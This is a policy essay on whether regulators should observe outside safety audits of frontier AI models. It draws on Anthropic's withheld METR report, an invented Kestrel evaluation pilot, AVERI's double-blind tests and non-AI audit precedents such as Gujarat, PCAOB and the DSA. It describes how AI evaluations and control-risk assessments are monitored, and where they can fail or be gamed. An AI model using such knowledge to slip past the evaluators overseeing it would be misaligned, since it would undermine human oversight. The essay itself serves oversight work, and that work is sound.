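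Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on the day of the deadline. White (2026) wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and considered it right for the committee to examine them. However, White said the company could provide neither the full report nor the omitted parts, because the missing information was highly commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers' work. White did not address the redactions individually. "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work," White wrote, describing this as a trade-off that Anthropic was continuing to assess.

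Byrne (2026) replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but argued that Anthropic could still show it to a committee in confidence. He also wrote that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety.

Byrne has the better argument on the reason Anthropic gave, because information shared with a few MPs would speed up other developers only if it reached them. Anthropic may be worried about leaks, though it did not say so. MPs have legal protection for what they say in Parliament, so the company could do little if one of them read out a passage in a debate. Anthropic may also expect other parliaments to make the same request.

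These concerns call for precautions, not a flat refusal. Anthropic could let the committee's members read the report under supervision, without taking copies. Or it could show the evidence to the UK AI Security Institute, which already works with the company on the security of its models, and the institute could tell the committee whether the evidence supports METR's conclusions.

#### What the committee can compel

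Byrne has so far asked Anthropic for the report but has not ordered the company to produce it. Commons committees like his have a formal power to send for "persons, papers and records". If the company refused an order, the committee could complain to the whole House of Commons, which could declare the company in contempt of Parliament. That would be embarrassing but would probably have little other effect, since the Commons has not fined anyone since 1666.

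The power also works badly across borders. Anthropic has staff in Britain whom the committee could summon, but the company and METR are both based in California, and the committee has no practical way to make them hand over documents kept there. A Commons committee did obtain internal Facebook documents in 2018, but it got them from the founder of another American company, who happened to have them with him in London.

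The committee can still question Anthropic's executives in public, publish its correspondence and recommend new laws. It can't stop a company from developing a model, or change what METR's agreement with Anthropic allows METR to publish. The EU's AI Office has more power because it can demand information from providers and fine those that refuse.

### Relying on the auditor's word

This process gave Anthropic an expert second opinion on its own data. The public received METR's conclusions, a general idea of the evidence and an assurance that the rest exists. A parliamentary committee that asked for more currently has only the same information as the public.

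The value of this depends on how much people trust METR, and they have good reasons to. METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations even from employees of the leading ones. It also published things that Anthropic would probably have preferred to keep quiet. However, METR needs Anthropic's permission to return, and one of the evaluators on this study was discussing a job with the company. Because the evidence was not published, other researchers cannot use it to check whether METR was too lenient and have to rely on METR's disclosure.

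The Code of Practice does little to restrict companies' control over what evaluators publish. Its limit on delaying publication covers tests of a model on the market, but not a study of how quickly a company's research is progressing. Confidentiality agreements also override its rule on sending evaluators' reports to the AI Office.

METR also advises the AI Office, under contract, on how to assess the risk of losing control of AI. It can therefore teach the regulator what to look for, but presumably cannot share what it saw at Anthropic. The Office would have to ask Anthropic for that information, and METR's table of the evidence it was not free to discuss would be a good place to start.

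## The roles a regulator can take in someone else's audit

METR and Anthropic arranged the November study between themselves, and the British committee could ask for the evidence only after Anthropic had removed it. A public authority could join an audit like this much earlier. Its role could range from running the audit to only observing it, and the choice affects who sees the results and who takes the blame if they are wrong.

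| The authority's role | Who chooses the auditor | Who sees raw results | Who can publish | Who answers for the conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conducts the audit | Nobody; the authority uses its own staff | The authority | The authority, within secrecy rules | The authority |
| Commissions it | The authority | The auditor and the authority | The authority, unless the contract lets the auditor publish | The auditor for its work, the authority for adopting it |
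| Approves or supervises the auditor | Usually the company, from approved auditors | The auditor; the authority can check samples | The auditor or the company, under the scheme's rules | The auditor; the authority answers for approving it |
| Observes | The company, or whoever ordered the audit | The auditor; the authority sees what the parties agree | The auditor, as far as its contract allows | The auditor |
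| Receives the report | The company | The auditor | The auditor or the company | The auditor |
| Stays out | The company | The auditor | The auditor or the company | The auditor |

The Commission takes the first role when AI Office staff evaluate a model under Article 92, and the second when it appoints independent experts to do so. The experts work on the Commission's behalf, so the Commission is still responsible if it fines a company on the basis of a flawed test.

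A body that supervises auditors may never see the raw results of a particular audit, but its decisions affect every audit they do. In American accounting, this role belongs to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a non-profit that Congress created after the Enron scandal to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI, with government-approved standards and the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation. Tlaie and Farrell would instead have national authorities, such as specialised safety institutes, certify or accredit evaluators.

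A regulator can choose the auditor while the developer pays. An Illinois law will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits from 2028 and publish summaries, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Under that law, the developer both chooses and pays the auditor. Miles Brundage has suggested a rule under which "auditees can pay but not select". An authority could then assign Kestrel, the invented Copenhagen evaluator, to a developer and send the developer the bill. Kestrel would no longer have to please the developer to get its next contract, and the authority would not have to pay €500,000.

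Roles lower in the table can have advantages over higher ones. An authority that receives a complete report may learn more than one whose official sat through two days of testing. But an observer could notice tests that the auditor tried and abandoned, which a report may leave out.

Sometimes a regulator should stay out of an audit. In early 2026, METR ran a pilot assessment of the risk that AI agents inside AI companies go rogue. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) lists Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI as participants. Four competitors may find it easier to try out a new kind of audit without a regulator involved. The AI Office also has only about 40 people for the most advanced models, so it will have to stay out of most audits.

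### No legal right to observe

Here, an observer is a public authority that may watch an audit led by someone else but does not direct it or decide its result. Neither the AI Act nor the Code of Practice gives any public authority this status in an external evaluation, though the Code lets the AI Office read about the evaluation afterwards. The European Commission's implementing regulation covers access to models and the appointment of experts but not observers, so a national authority has no right to watch even the Commission's own evaluations.

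An authority that wants to watch an audit needs an agreement with both the developer and the evaluator. The developer has to consent because it controls the building and the model. The evaluator can't simply bring an official along, because its contract normally forbids it to share what it sees.

EU AI governance has formal observers elsewhere. Article 65 of the AI Act gives an observer's seat on the AI Board to the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. The Supervisor can attend and join discussions but has no vote. Because the Act grants the seat, the Board can't withdraw it after a disagreement.

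The observers in the drafting of the Code had a weaker position. They attended at the invitation of the AI Office, which asked public bodies from around the world that work on the risks of general-purpose AI to join a plenary of nearly 1,000 participants, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. But the chairs did ask observers as well as participants for written comments on the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

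Neither arrangement is a very good template for an audit. Board members and drafters discuss policy, while an official who watches an audit might see how to make a model produce instructions for a weapon, or how a company trains its models. The meaning of "observer" also varies, from a guaranteed seat without a vote in one case to an invitation to send comments in the other, so anyone who uses the word for an audit has to define it.

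### An invented pilot: Kestrel and two authorities

Suppose the developer paying Kestrel €500,000 to test its new model agrees to let two public bodies watch. The AI Office will send two officials and Denmark's market surveillance authority will send one. Kestrel has 20 business days to do the testing in a secure room at the developer's Dublin office. The four parties sign an observation agreement before testing starts.

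| Term | What the parties must settle | What they agree in this pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Attendance | Who may come, to which sessions, and whether anyone can send them out | Three named officials attend the opening and closing meetings and any four days of testing they choose; the developer can't exclude them from those |
| Documents | What the observers may read and whether they may keep it | They read the test plan, the scoring rules and Kestrel's contract in the room, and take away only their own notes |
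| Questions | Whom they may ask, and when | Only Kestrel, at the end of each day; Kestrel records the questions and answers |
| Raw results | Whether they see the model's answers or just the scores | They pick 50 transcripts, from which Kestrel removes dangerous details |
| Confidentiality | Which colleagues may know, and which secrecy rules apply | Named superiors only; the AI Act's confidentiality rules apply to everything |
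| Later use in enforcement | Whether an authority may act on what it saw | The officials may report signs of a serious risk; for anything else, the AI Office has to make a formal request |
| Public mention | Whether the company or the auditor may name the authority | Only in an agreed sentence: officials attended part of the testing, did not direct it and do not endorse the result |

The parties restrict copies partly because anyone can use the EU's access-to-documents law to request documents the Commission holds. That law has exceptions for commercial secrets and for audits, but a cautious developer would rather not rely on them. The agreement mentions the AI Act's confidentiality rules because those rules protect information that authorities obtain in carrying out their tasks, and lawyers could argue about whether a voluntary visit is one of those tasks.

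The last term matters most for the developer's marketing, because most readers of a press release would take "Tested in the presence of the European Commission" as approval.

#### A dispute over refusals

On the sixth day, with an AI Office official in the room, Kestrel asks the model version without safeguards 200 times to plan a difficult step in growing a virus. The model gets the plan right 20 times and wrong 150 times, and refuses 30 times. Kestrel had not expected this version to refuse, and the scoring rules don't cover refusals.

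The developer's safety policy calls for extra safeguards if the model succeeds more than 20% of the time, so the result depends on what Kestrel does with the 30 refusals:

- If they count as failures, the model succeeds in 20 of 200 attempts, or 10%.
- If Kestrel leaves them out, it succeeds in 20 of 170, or about 12%.
- If they count as successes, as OpenAI counted them for GPT-6 Astra, it succeeds in 50 of 200, or 25%.

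The developer's engineer suggests counting the refusals as failures, and Kestrel agrees. The official thinks this is a mistake but can't overrule it. Later that day, the official asks Kestrel for its reasons and includes the refusals in the sample of transcripts. In 12 of the 30, the model had written most of a correct plan before it stopped. Kestrel rereads the transcripts, decides that 10% alone would mislead readers, and puts all three figures in its report.

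Kestrel still chose the method and is still responsible for the conclusion. The official only asked a question, but it influenced the report. Whether that is a success or a breach of the observer's role depends on how one distinguishes asking from directing. I would not want an agreement that forbade this question. But if the official had said "we would count those as successes", Kestrel might have felt it had no choice, and the report would have become partly the AI Office's.

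An official who saw only the final scores would have missed the problem. If the developer offers observers many days on site but no transcripts, the observers should ask for fewer days and some transcripts.

#### The Danish official

Denmark's authority supervises products that other companies build on the model, such as laboratory software from a Danish start-up, but has no power over the model itself. Under the European Commission's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories provide the documentation meant for national authorities only when the AI Office requests it. The request must state its legal basis and purpose and cover only what is strictly necessary. In the Dublin office, the Danish official sees much that such a request might not have produced.

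The developer will probably notice this and want to give Denmark a narrower role than the AI Office, which would be reasonable. The Danish official could attend the sessions on how the model behaves inside other companies' products and skip those on its training. A national authority that isn't concerned with any such products would struggle to justify attending, except to learn how these tests work.

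### What public bodies have tried so far

In the public record up to early December 2026, no regulator appears to have formally observed an outside audit of a general-purpose model. In the published pilots, the public bodies that took part did the testing themselves or helped run the project.

#### Joint tests by safety institutes

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes has run three joint testing exercises. In the first, in autumn 2024, American, British and Singaporean teams tested Llama-3.1 405B, a Meta model with public weights. They met weekly and chose old, easy tests because they wanted to compare methods rather than learn anything new about the model.

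On a set of primary-school maths problems, Singapore's team measured an accuracy of 89.9%, compared with 94.8% for the British team and 96.4% for the American team, according to Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024). The teams shared their code and the model's full answers, and traced the differences to how their software picked out the final answer and how long an answer it let the model write. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

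On a reading test, the American team measured a score of 82.7 and the British team 73.3. The Americans had asked the model to reason step by step and had spent more time improving their instructions. The gap came from these choices, not from a mistake by either team. An observer would need to see such choices in a commercial audit, where one evaluator usually works alone and produces one number.

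The EU joined the second exercise, in February 2025, which tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led it (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, 2025). The AI Office had a larger role in the third exercise, on AI agents in July 2025, as one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*, 2025). In December 2025 the network changed its name, and it now focuses on the science of measurement and evaluation (CADE, *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*).

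The exercises gave AI Office staff practice they will need to run or observe evaluations. But the exercises are a poor guide to how an observer should behave, because the participants were all public bodies working as equals and none had to give a verdict on a company.

#### AVERI's pilots

AVERI, an institute that promotes audits of AI companies, planned audit pilots from the start but did not intend to become a regular auditor. Brundage wrote in *The Launch of AVERI* that its aim was "to go from 0 to 1 rather than 1 to 100", meaning that it would show that a kind of audit was possible and leave others to do it at scale.

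In August 2026, AVERI and Google published a first result. They ran the test in a trusted execution environment, a kind of protected computer that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute had tried earlier. Google loaded the weights of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, inexpensive model, and AVERI loaded unpublished safety questions from the industry consortium MLCommons. Both had to approve the code before it ran. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) reports that Google could not see the questions and AVERI could not see the weights.

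AVERI took no payment, and it alone decrypted and graded the answers. According to MINT Research, Google then received a confidential report, and neither organisation published a safety score. So the public learned that the method worked but not whether the model was safe, which is acceptable for a test of a method but would be unsatisfactory for an audit.

The secrecy was also incomplete. AVERI accepted that it could not inspect some of Google's code, and Google's own services helped verify that the protected computer was genuine.

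After AVERI's run, Singapore's AI Safety Institute, a public body, tested the same model with its own private questions, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. The institute was a second tester and did not observe AVERI's work.

The same design could suit an observer. The parties decide in advance who receives the results, so they could let an authority see the scores but not the weights or the questions. But this would add another organisation, with its own lawyers, to a process in which legal agreements and code review were already the main burden. The encryption slowed the computation by less than 5%.

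Singapore has also run a sandbox with Google that tested AI agents in areas such as quality assurance and social assistance. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *AI Agents* (2026) describes Google and Singapore's agencies as joint leaders, so the sandbox was a partnership rather than an audit that the government observed.

### How medical device regulators do it

Medical device regulation offers a fuller precedent than any in AI. A company that sells pacemakers in five countries could face five inspections of the same factory. Under the Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP), a single audit by a private organisation covers the manufacturer's quality management system, which is the set of procedures it uses to design, make and monitor its products. The regulators of Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States can all use the resulting report.

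These regulators don't conduct or commission the audits. They decide which organisations may do them, and they watch some of them at work.

#### The pilot, 2014 to 2016

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published the results of a three-year trial in its *Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP) Final Pilot Report* (2017). Thirteen auditing organisations took part, all of which already worked for Canada's regulator. By the end, only three had full recognition. The regulators had planned to watch each organisation do one audit before recognising it, but raised this to three, and the scheduling took much longer than they had hoped. They watched 16 audits in all, one of which ended early at the manufacturer's request.

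In a sample of 108 of the auditors' reports, 88% complied with the programme's requirements. Four regulators also each read the same 61 reports to judge whether they could base a decision on them. All four said they could for only 36 reports (59%), below the target of more than 80%. Canada did not take part in this check because it relies on certificates instead of reports.

The regulators also dropped a target for how often they should reach the same conclusion from a report, since each judged the report against different national rules. In many cases a regulator could use a report after asking the auditor for more detail. The programme then rewrote its report template.

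The AI Office and a national authority could run into the same problem with Kestrel's report. The AI Office wants to know about systemic risk and the national authority about a particular product, so both should tell Kestrel what they need before it designs its tests.

Manufacturers were slow to volunteer. The organisers wanted about 330 factories and got 161, fewer than 5% of the roughly 3,300 manufacturers. They expected more to join because Canada had announced that it would replace its own audit scheme with MDSAP. Organisers of AI pilots should expect the same reluctance as long as developers gain nothing by taking part.

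#### Official observers

MDSAP has three kinds of member, as FDA's *MDSAP Roles and Responsibilities* (2024) sets out.

| | Full member | Official observer | Affiliate member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions | Takes them by consensus with the other full members | Can comment and propose alternatives | None |
| Meetings | All | Open meetings; closed ones only by invitation | Parts of the annual forum; others only by invitation |
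| Audit reports | Full access to the shared database | Access to the reporting data in it | Has to ask the manufacturer |
| Watching audits | Chooses which audits to watch | Needs training and the manufacturer's consent | No stated right |

An official observer can help draft the programme's documents and use audit reports under its own law. It must also supply at least one trained assessor, who can help examine the auditing organisations. A regulator normally has to be an observer for two years before it can apply for full membership.

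The EU became an observer because of confidentiality requirements. FDAnews' *EU to Observe IMDRF Single Audit Program* reported in 2015 that, according to an FDA official, EU countries could not join because every participant needed a confidentiality agreement with every other. The 28 countries then in the EU would have needed 112 separate agreements with the four full members. As an observer, the EU only had to promise confidentiality as far as its laws allow. Officials from member states can represent it without agreements of their own.

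For AI audits, the AI Office could likewise sign one agreement with a developer and bring in national officials under it. A developer that would refuse to negotiate with 27 governments might well accept three experts from Denmark, France and Spain in the Office's delegation.

#### Watching the auditor

When full members watch an audit, they are checking the auditor and not the manufacturer. FDA's *Guidance for regulatory Authority Assessors on the Method of Assessment* (2019) describes the procedure:

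1. The regulator chooses which audit to watch. It considers who the auditors are, how risky the devices are and whether the manufacturer has had problems.
2. The auditing organisation sends it the audit plan, earlier reports on the manufacturer, and its reasons for the choice of auditors and the length of the audit.
3. During the audit, the regulator's assessors must not interfere or try to influence the conclusion. They should not talk to the manufacturer at all.
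4. They discuss the audit with the auditors only once it is over.
5. They read the auditors' report and then send the auditing organisation their findings about its work.

The first step is the most worth copying, because an evaluator that picks which of its tests the AI Office may watch will pick a well-prepared one with a cooperative client. The Office is already working on a way to score external evaluators, and it could learn more about Kestrel from watching three of its tests than from reading its staff's CVs. Developers don't have to let the Office in for this purpose, but the Office could give less credit to an evaluator it has never been able to watch.

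The ban on talking is stricter than the terms of the hypothetical pilot, where the official could ask questions every evening. It protects the auditor's independence very well, and it suits factory audits because auditors can return to the factory later. An AI evaluator may lose access to the model on the last day, after which nobody can rerun a badly scored test. For AI audits, it seems better to let observers ask factual questions each day, with a written record, as long as they keep their opinions until the end.

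This procedure applies to regulators that supervise the auditors. Official observers attend as guests, and the programme limits their number so that they don't overburden the company. The EU has been an official observer for more than a decade. It is working on a report template that would let a single audit satisfy both MDSAP and its own device rules, but it needs to see such combined audits in practice. In July 2026, *Call to manufacturers* (2026), from the industry association MedTech Europe, asked companies to volunteer to let the Commission and national authorities watch these audits.

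## What an observing regulator changes for access and legitimacy

In the hypothetical Dublin pilot, the officials who watch Kestrel's tests could affect what the developer shows Kestrel and how much outsiders trust Kestrel's report. Their presence could lead to less access but more trust. For example, a nervous developer might show Kestrel less than usual and then advertise that the European Commission observed the tests.

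### What the developer shows

Suppose that on the third day of an audit the developer says it can't provide the reasoning traces it had promised. If an official is present, the AI Office knows by that evening. Otherwise it would probably find out from the model report, around the time of the release. A developer that expects the Office to find out the same day has a good reason to keep its promises.

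The developer also has a reason to volunteer less. An official who notices a worrying internal document can't take a copy, but the Office can later send a formal request that describes the document precisely. The developer's lawyers would expect this and might tell engineers to answer only in writing.

An observing regulator's effect on access probably depends on whether the developer had already promised that access. Signatories of the Code of Practice have promised evaluators adequate time and information, and a regulator's presence makes it harder to break that promise. But developers mostly grant interviews and share internal messages voluntarily, and could easily stop if a regulator were observing. Officials should therefore attend the testing but not the interviews.

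### The parts of legitimacy

An audit is legitimate if the people it affects have good reasons to accept its result, even if they dislike it. Those reasons fall into five categories.

| Part | What to ask | What an observer can add | What an observer can't add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | Did the testers know what they were doing? | An expert official may notice a bad scoring rule | Skills that the evaluator lacks |
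| Independence | Could the evaluator afford to report bad news? | A witness to any pressure during the test | Another source of income or access |
| Fair procedure | Did everyone follow rules agreed beforehand? | Confirmation that the evaluator kept to its plan | Power to make anyone keep to it |
| Openness | Can outsiders examine the evidence? | Confirmation that unpublished evidence exists | The right to publish it |
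| Mandate from law | Did a law authorise the audit? | Nothing, if the observer attends by agreement | Legal authority for a private contract |

To keep the procedure fair, Brundage and colleagues want companies to have structured opportunities to correct factual errors without unduly influencing the conclusions. An observer could be useful here, because correction and influence can occur in the same conversation. A developer's engineer might point out that Kestrel used the wrong model version, and then suggest a milder word than "dangerous".

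The biggest problem is that an invited observer can't give an audit the legitimacy of a state mandate, even though an official's presence suggests that the state stands behind the audit. An official without technical training also adds little competence, and readers of a press release won't know whether the official who attended had that training.

### The Gujarat trial

The best evidence on how to make paid auditors honest comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there have had to hire private auditors, who measure the plants' pollution three times a year and report to the state regulator. The rules looked strict, because the regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its certification.

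But the plants chose and paid their auditors, and hardly anyone checked the readings. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a typical textile plant. At that price, some auditors presumably skipped some measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator's help. Their sample was all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. They randomly selected 233 for the new arrangement and left the other 240 under the old one. The new arrangement ran for two years and had four parts:

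- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to remeasure a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The least accurate quarter of auditors got 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half got 52,500.

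Under the old arrangement, 29% of audits reported pollution within the legal limit when the back-check found it was above. Many of these false readings were just below the limit, perhaps because a narrow pass looks more believable than a very low one. The new arrangement cut false passes by 23 percentage points, or about 80%, to about 6% of readings.

Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at the same time. When Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two arrangements, they still found more truthful reports under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

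The plants then cut their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread in readings, and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. The researchers think plants cut pollution because they expected the regulator to receive more reliable reports. The regulator could act on those reports by closing a plant or cutting off its electricity, and it often punished plants when it had evidence.

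The trial can't show how much each part contributed, because every plant in the new arrangement got all of the parts. Some non-experimental evidence suggests that the accuracy payments helped. The researchers argued that back-checks alone would be a weak incentive, since an auditor known for leniency would still find clients.

That argument suggests that observation is unlikely to fix paid audits. If the developer still chooses and pays Kestrel, having two officials in the room is a weaker version of one part of the Gujarat package, because the officials watch Kestrel measure but nobody repeats the measurements.

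### Auditors that American inspectors can and can't reach

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the American body that inspects accounting firms, lets companies choose and pay their own auditors. It must also inspect foreign firms that audit companies registered with the US securities regulator, but some governments block these inspections. Researchers can therefore compare auditors the PCAOB can inspect with those it can't.

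Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, compared auditors in countries that allowed PCAOB inspections with auditors in countries that refused them. Auditors open to inspection more often warned that a client might not survive and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls, and their clients manipulated earnings less. Governments did not refuse inspections at random, so other differences between the two groups of countries might explain these results. But Lamoreaux saw no difference between the groups before the inspections began, which makes this explanation less likely.

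The effect appeared both in countries with their own audit regulator and in countries without one. This suggests that a second authority can help even where one already exists, which is mildly encouraging for a national body that wants to join the AI Office in an audit.

An auditor who fears inspectors may issue more warnings out of excessive caution, so more warnings do not always mean better audits. The fall in earnings manipulation is stronger evidence that the accounts improved.

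Company accounts usually become better and more trusted at the same time, which makes it hard to tell how much the trust itself matters. In *Real Effects of Financial Reporting Quality and Credibility*, Shroff tried to separate the two by studying non-American companies that were not subject to American rules but shared an auditor with companies that were, and matching them with similar companies. Shroff reports that the quality of the accounts improved first and their credibility rose later.

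The business publication CFO reported that the sample covered 35 countries. Companies responded to the increased oversight by raising extra outside capital worth 0.5% of their assets and increasing capital spending by 0.3% of assets. For a company with assets of €1 billion, that is €5 million more in outside capital and €3 million more in capital spending. These amounts are small, but the people who supplied the money risked it in reliance on the accounts, which is stronger evidence of credibility than a survey would be.

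If Shroff's result carries over to AI, a visit from an official would not immediately make a company more credible. The PCAOB also goes beyond observing, since it examines how firms did their audits, decides who may audit listed companies and can impose fines.

Even so, public inspectors have their own problems. In *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, Gipper, Leuz and Maffett mention scarce resources, political pressure and capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it supervises. They quote a critic who wrote in 2010 that the PCAOB looked much like the system it had replaced, "slow to act, veiled in secrecy and weak".

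### The Digital Services Act audits

The EU has experience with company-paid audits under the Digital Services Act (DSA). These audits cover platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and the Commission receives the reports. The auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must not have provided other services to the platform in the previous 12 months, and can't audit it for more than ten years in a row.

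The Commission doesn't observe these audits, but it has an obvious interest in them and can investigate and fine the same platforms. Three big accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of the first 19 audits, according to Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*

#### Missing verdicts

In those first audits, the auditors often gave no verdict on duties that the Commission was already investigating. In *Beyond Self-Reporting*, Zornetta (2026) counted 19 such cases for AliExpress, 14 each for Facebook and Instagram, and six for TikTok.

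The auditors' stated reason was that the Commission might have evidence they hadn't seen. Albert suspects they also feared legal trouble if the Commission later contradicted them. Their industry group had advised members to withhold conclusions in many such cases.

Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, found nothing in the DSA that allows this. EY could not blame Facebook either, because EY wrote that the company had "cooperated fully" with its requests related to the investigation. The Commission's interest seems to have made EY more guarded than Facebook. This is only weak evidence about AI developers, because the DSA obliges platforms to give auditors access.

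The audit gaps covered important duties. AliExpress's first auditor had given no opinion on the company's obligations to assess and mitigate systemic risks. In July 2026 the Commission fined AliExpress €550 million over unsafe and counterfeit goods and ordered it to plan how it would "remedy the breach" of those obligations, as Corder (2026) reported in *EU hits AliExpress with a record 550 million-euro fine*. AliExpress called the fine disproportionate.

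The PCAOB and the DSA seem to have pushed auditors in opposite directions, probably because the auditors faced different risks. PCAOB inspectors look for auditors who were too lenient, so an auditor is safer reporting a problem. When the Commission is investigating a platform under the DSA, the platform's auditor mainly fears that the Commission will contradict its findings, so it is safer giving no conclusion. An agreement that lets a regulator observe an AI audit should therefore require the evaluator to reach a conclusion even if the AI Office has an open case against the developer.

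#### X changes its auditor

One firm, FTI Consulting, gave opinions despite an investigation. It audited X and found that the company had not properly assessed its systemic risks. X said it had a separate assessment of data-related risks but never produced the document.

X declined to follow FTI's recommendations on these duties, citing the investigation among other reasons. It then hired BDO, a member of the industry group, and BDO gave no verdict on the duties the Commission was investigating. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) found that X's second audit contained no negative opinion on any individual obligation.

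A company may have good reasons to change its auditor, and the Commission did not always agree with FTI, which had found X compliant on researchers' access to public data when the Commission's preliminary findings were the opposite. But the switch shows that an evaluator like Kestrel risks being replaced when it reports bad news. An official who watched Kestrel's tests could not stop the developer from choosing another evaluator the next year.

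An honest auditor doesn't guarantee a better platform. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) notes that FTI rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running. Pornhub still refuses to check every visitor's age.

#### Weak tests

By KPMG's count, the share of positive opinions on individual obligations across all platforms rose from 72% in the first round to 79% in the second, while the share of negative opinions fell from 11% to 6%. Platforms may have improved, auditors may have become easier to satisfy, or both. KPMG is one of those auditors, so it is not ideally placed to judge.

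The auditors' methods give some reason for doubt. Holznagel found that EY judged Facebook by its own definitions, such as 72 hours for a "timely" decision. EY and other auditors also said they gave no opinion on how the platforms' algorithms worked.

Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Checkbox*, compared audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and found inconsistent methods and little technical depth. They cite research on the risk of relying on a platform's explanations. TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as the reason for recommending 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented on anything. Solarova and colleagues want auditors to create simulated users and record what the algorithm does, which is closer to how evaluators already test AI models.

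The European Commission could have objected to the missing verdicts, but by December 2025 it had not formally addressed them. It has since asked for evidence for an evaluation of the Act, which gave it a natural opportunity to address the missing verdicts.

### What carries over to AI models

| | Who chose and paid the auditor | What the authority could do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, new arrangement | Researchers chose; a central fund paid | Punish plants and decertify auditors; colleges remeasured 20% of readings | About 80% fewer false passes |
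| PCAOB inspections | The audited company | Examine the auditor's work and fine it | More warnings, less earnings manipulation |
| DSA audits | The platform | Receive the report; investigate and fine the platform | Many missing verdicts where the Commission was investigating |
| Observed AI audit | The developer | Watch, ask the evaluator questions, make formal requests later | No record yet |

Gujarat and the PCAOB had good results, but in both arrangements someone checked the auditor's work and the auditor could face consequences for doing it badly. An observing regulator may be unable to check the work or impose consequences, so these cases are not evidence that observation alone works.

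The AI Office is not a pure observer, though, because it can fine the developer under its other powers and give less weight to an evaluator whose work disappoints it. Its officials' presence can therefore influence both, even if they never mention these powers. The Danish official has no such powers over the model itself, so that official's presence should affect the developer less.

Pollution is also easier to check than a model's abilities. Two laboratories that sample the same chimney with the same equipment should get similar results, but competent teams can get quite different scores from the same model, as the safety institutes' joint tests showed. A gap between Kestrel's result and a back-check would therefore not prove that Kestrel had cheated. The back-checker should first rerun Kestrel's own code on the same version of the model before trying other prompts.

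The Gujarat plants also had legal limits, whereas no law sets an acceptable success rate for a model planning a step in growing a virus. Developers set their own thresholds. If the AI Office collected enough reports, it could still check whether suspiciously many results fall just below those thresholds.

Random assignment would be difficult for AI audits because there are so few qualified evaluators. While 42 audit firms worked in the two regions in the trial's first year, a biosecurity test might have three or four candidates, some with ties to the developer or its competitors.

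Back-checks could cost less for AI than for factories, since nobody has to travel to a site. In the Dublin pilot, Kestrel ran 200 attempts at one task. The officials could draw 40 of those transcripts at random, score them in the room before seeing Kestrel's scores, and then compare the two sets. This would test Kestrel's scoring but not its choice of prompts. It would stretch the observer's role a little, but Kestrel would still decide the result, and the public would get some evidence that someone else had checked the work.

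### The case for observing first

The best reason to start with observation is to learn. The AI Office will have to run its own evaluations of closed models, and its staff can learn how experienced testers deal with refusals, broken tools and impatient engineers. They should also test openly published models themselves, which requires no one's permission, but this won't show them how a developer behaves when a test starts to go badly.

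Observers could also help evaluators agree on methods. An official who has watched three firms test for biological risk may be the only person who knows that one counts refusals as failures and another leaves them out. Confidentiality would limit what the official could pass on, but the Office could publish a general note on how evaluators should report refusals, without naming anyone.

The legal risk is also fairly low, because an observer makes no decision that a developer could challenge in court. But if the AI Office later objects to a test that its own official watched without objecting, the developer will cite that silence. Observers should therefore put any serious doubts in writing before they leave.

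### The case against

The most serious objection to having a regulator observe audits is that it could create false assurance. In Gujarat, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all privately agreed that the old audits were unreliable, yet the auditors kept submitting reports on official forms. An observed AI audit could also become a formality, in which a Commission official attends the opening meeting and the press release includes a reassuring sentence.

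The disclaimer in the Dublin agreement helps only readers who notice it. The authority could protect readers better by publishing a short note on which sessions it attended, what it checked and what it could not see. If a developer won't allow such a note, the authority should decline the invitation.

Capture is harder to prevent. An observer who needs the developer's consent has a reason to be agreeable, because a difficult observer may not be invited back. Observers and developers can also become friendly over several visits without intending to. The AI Office can rotate its officials, choose which audits to ask to attend, and publish refusals. Developers could still refuse, however, so the problem would remain as long as observers have no legal right to attend.

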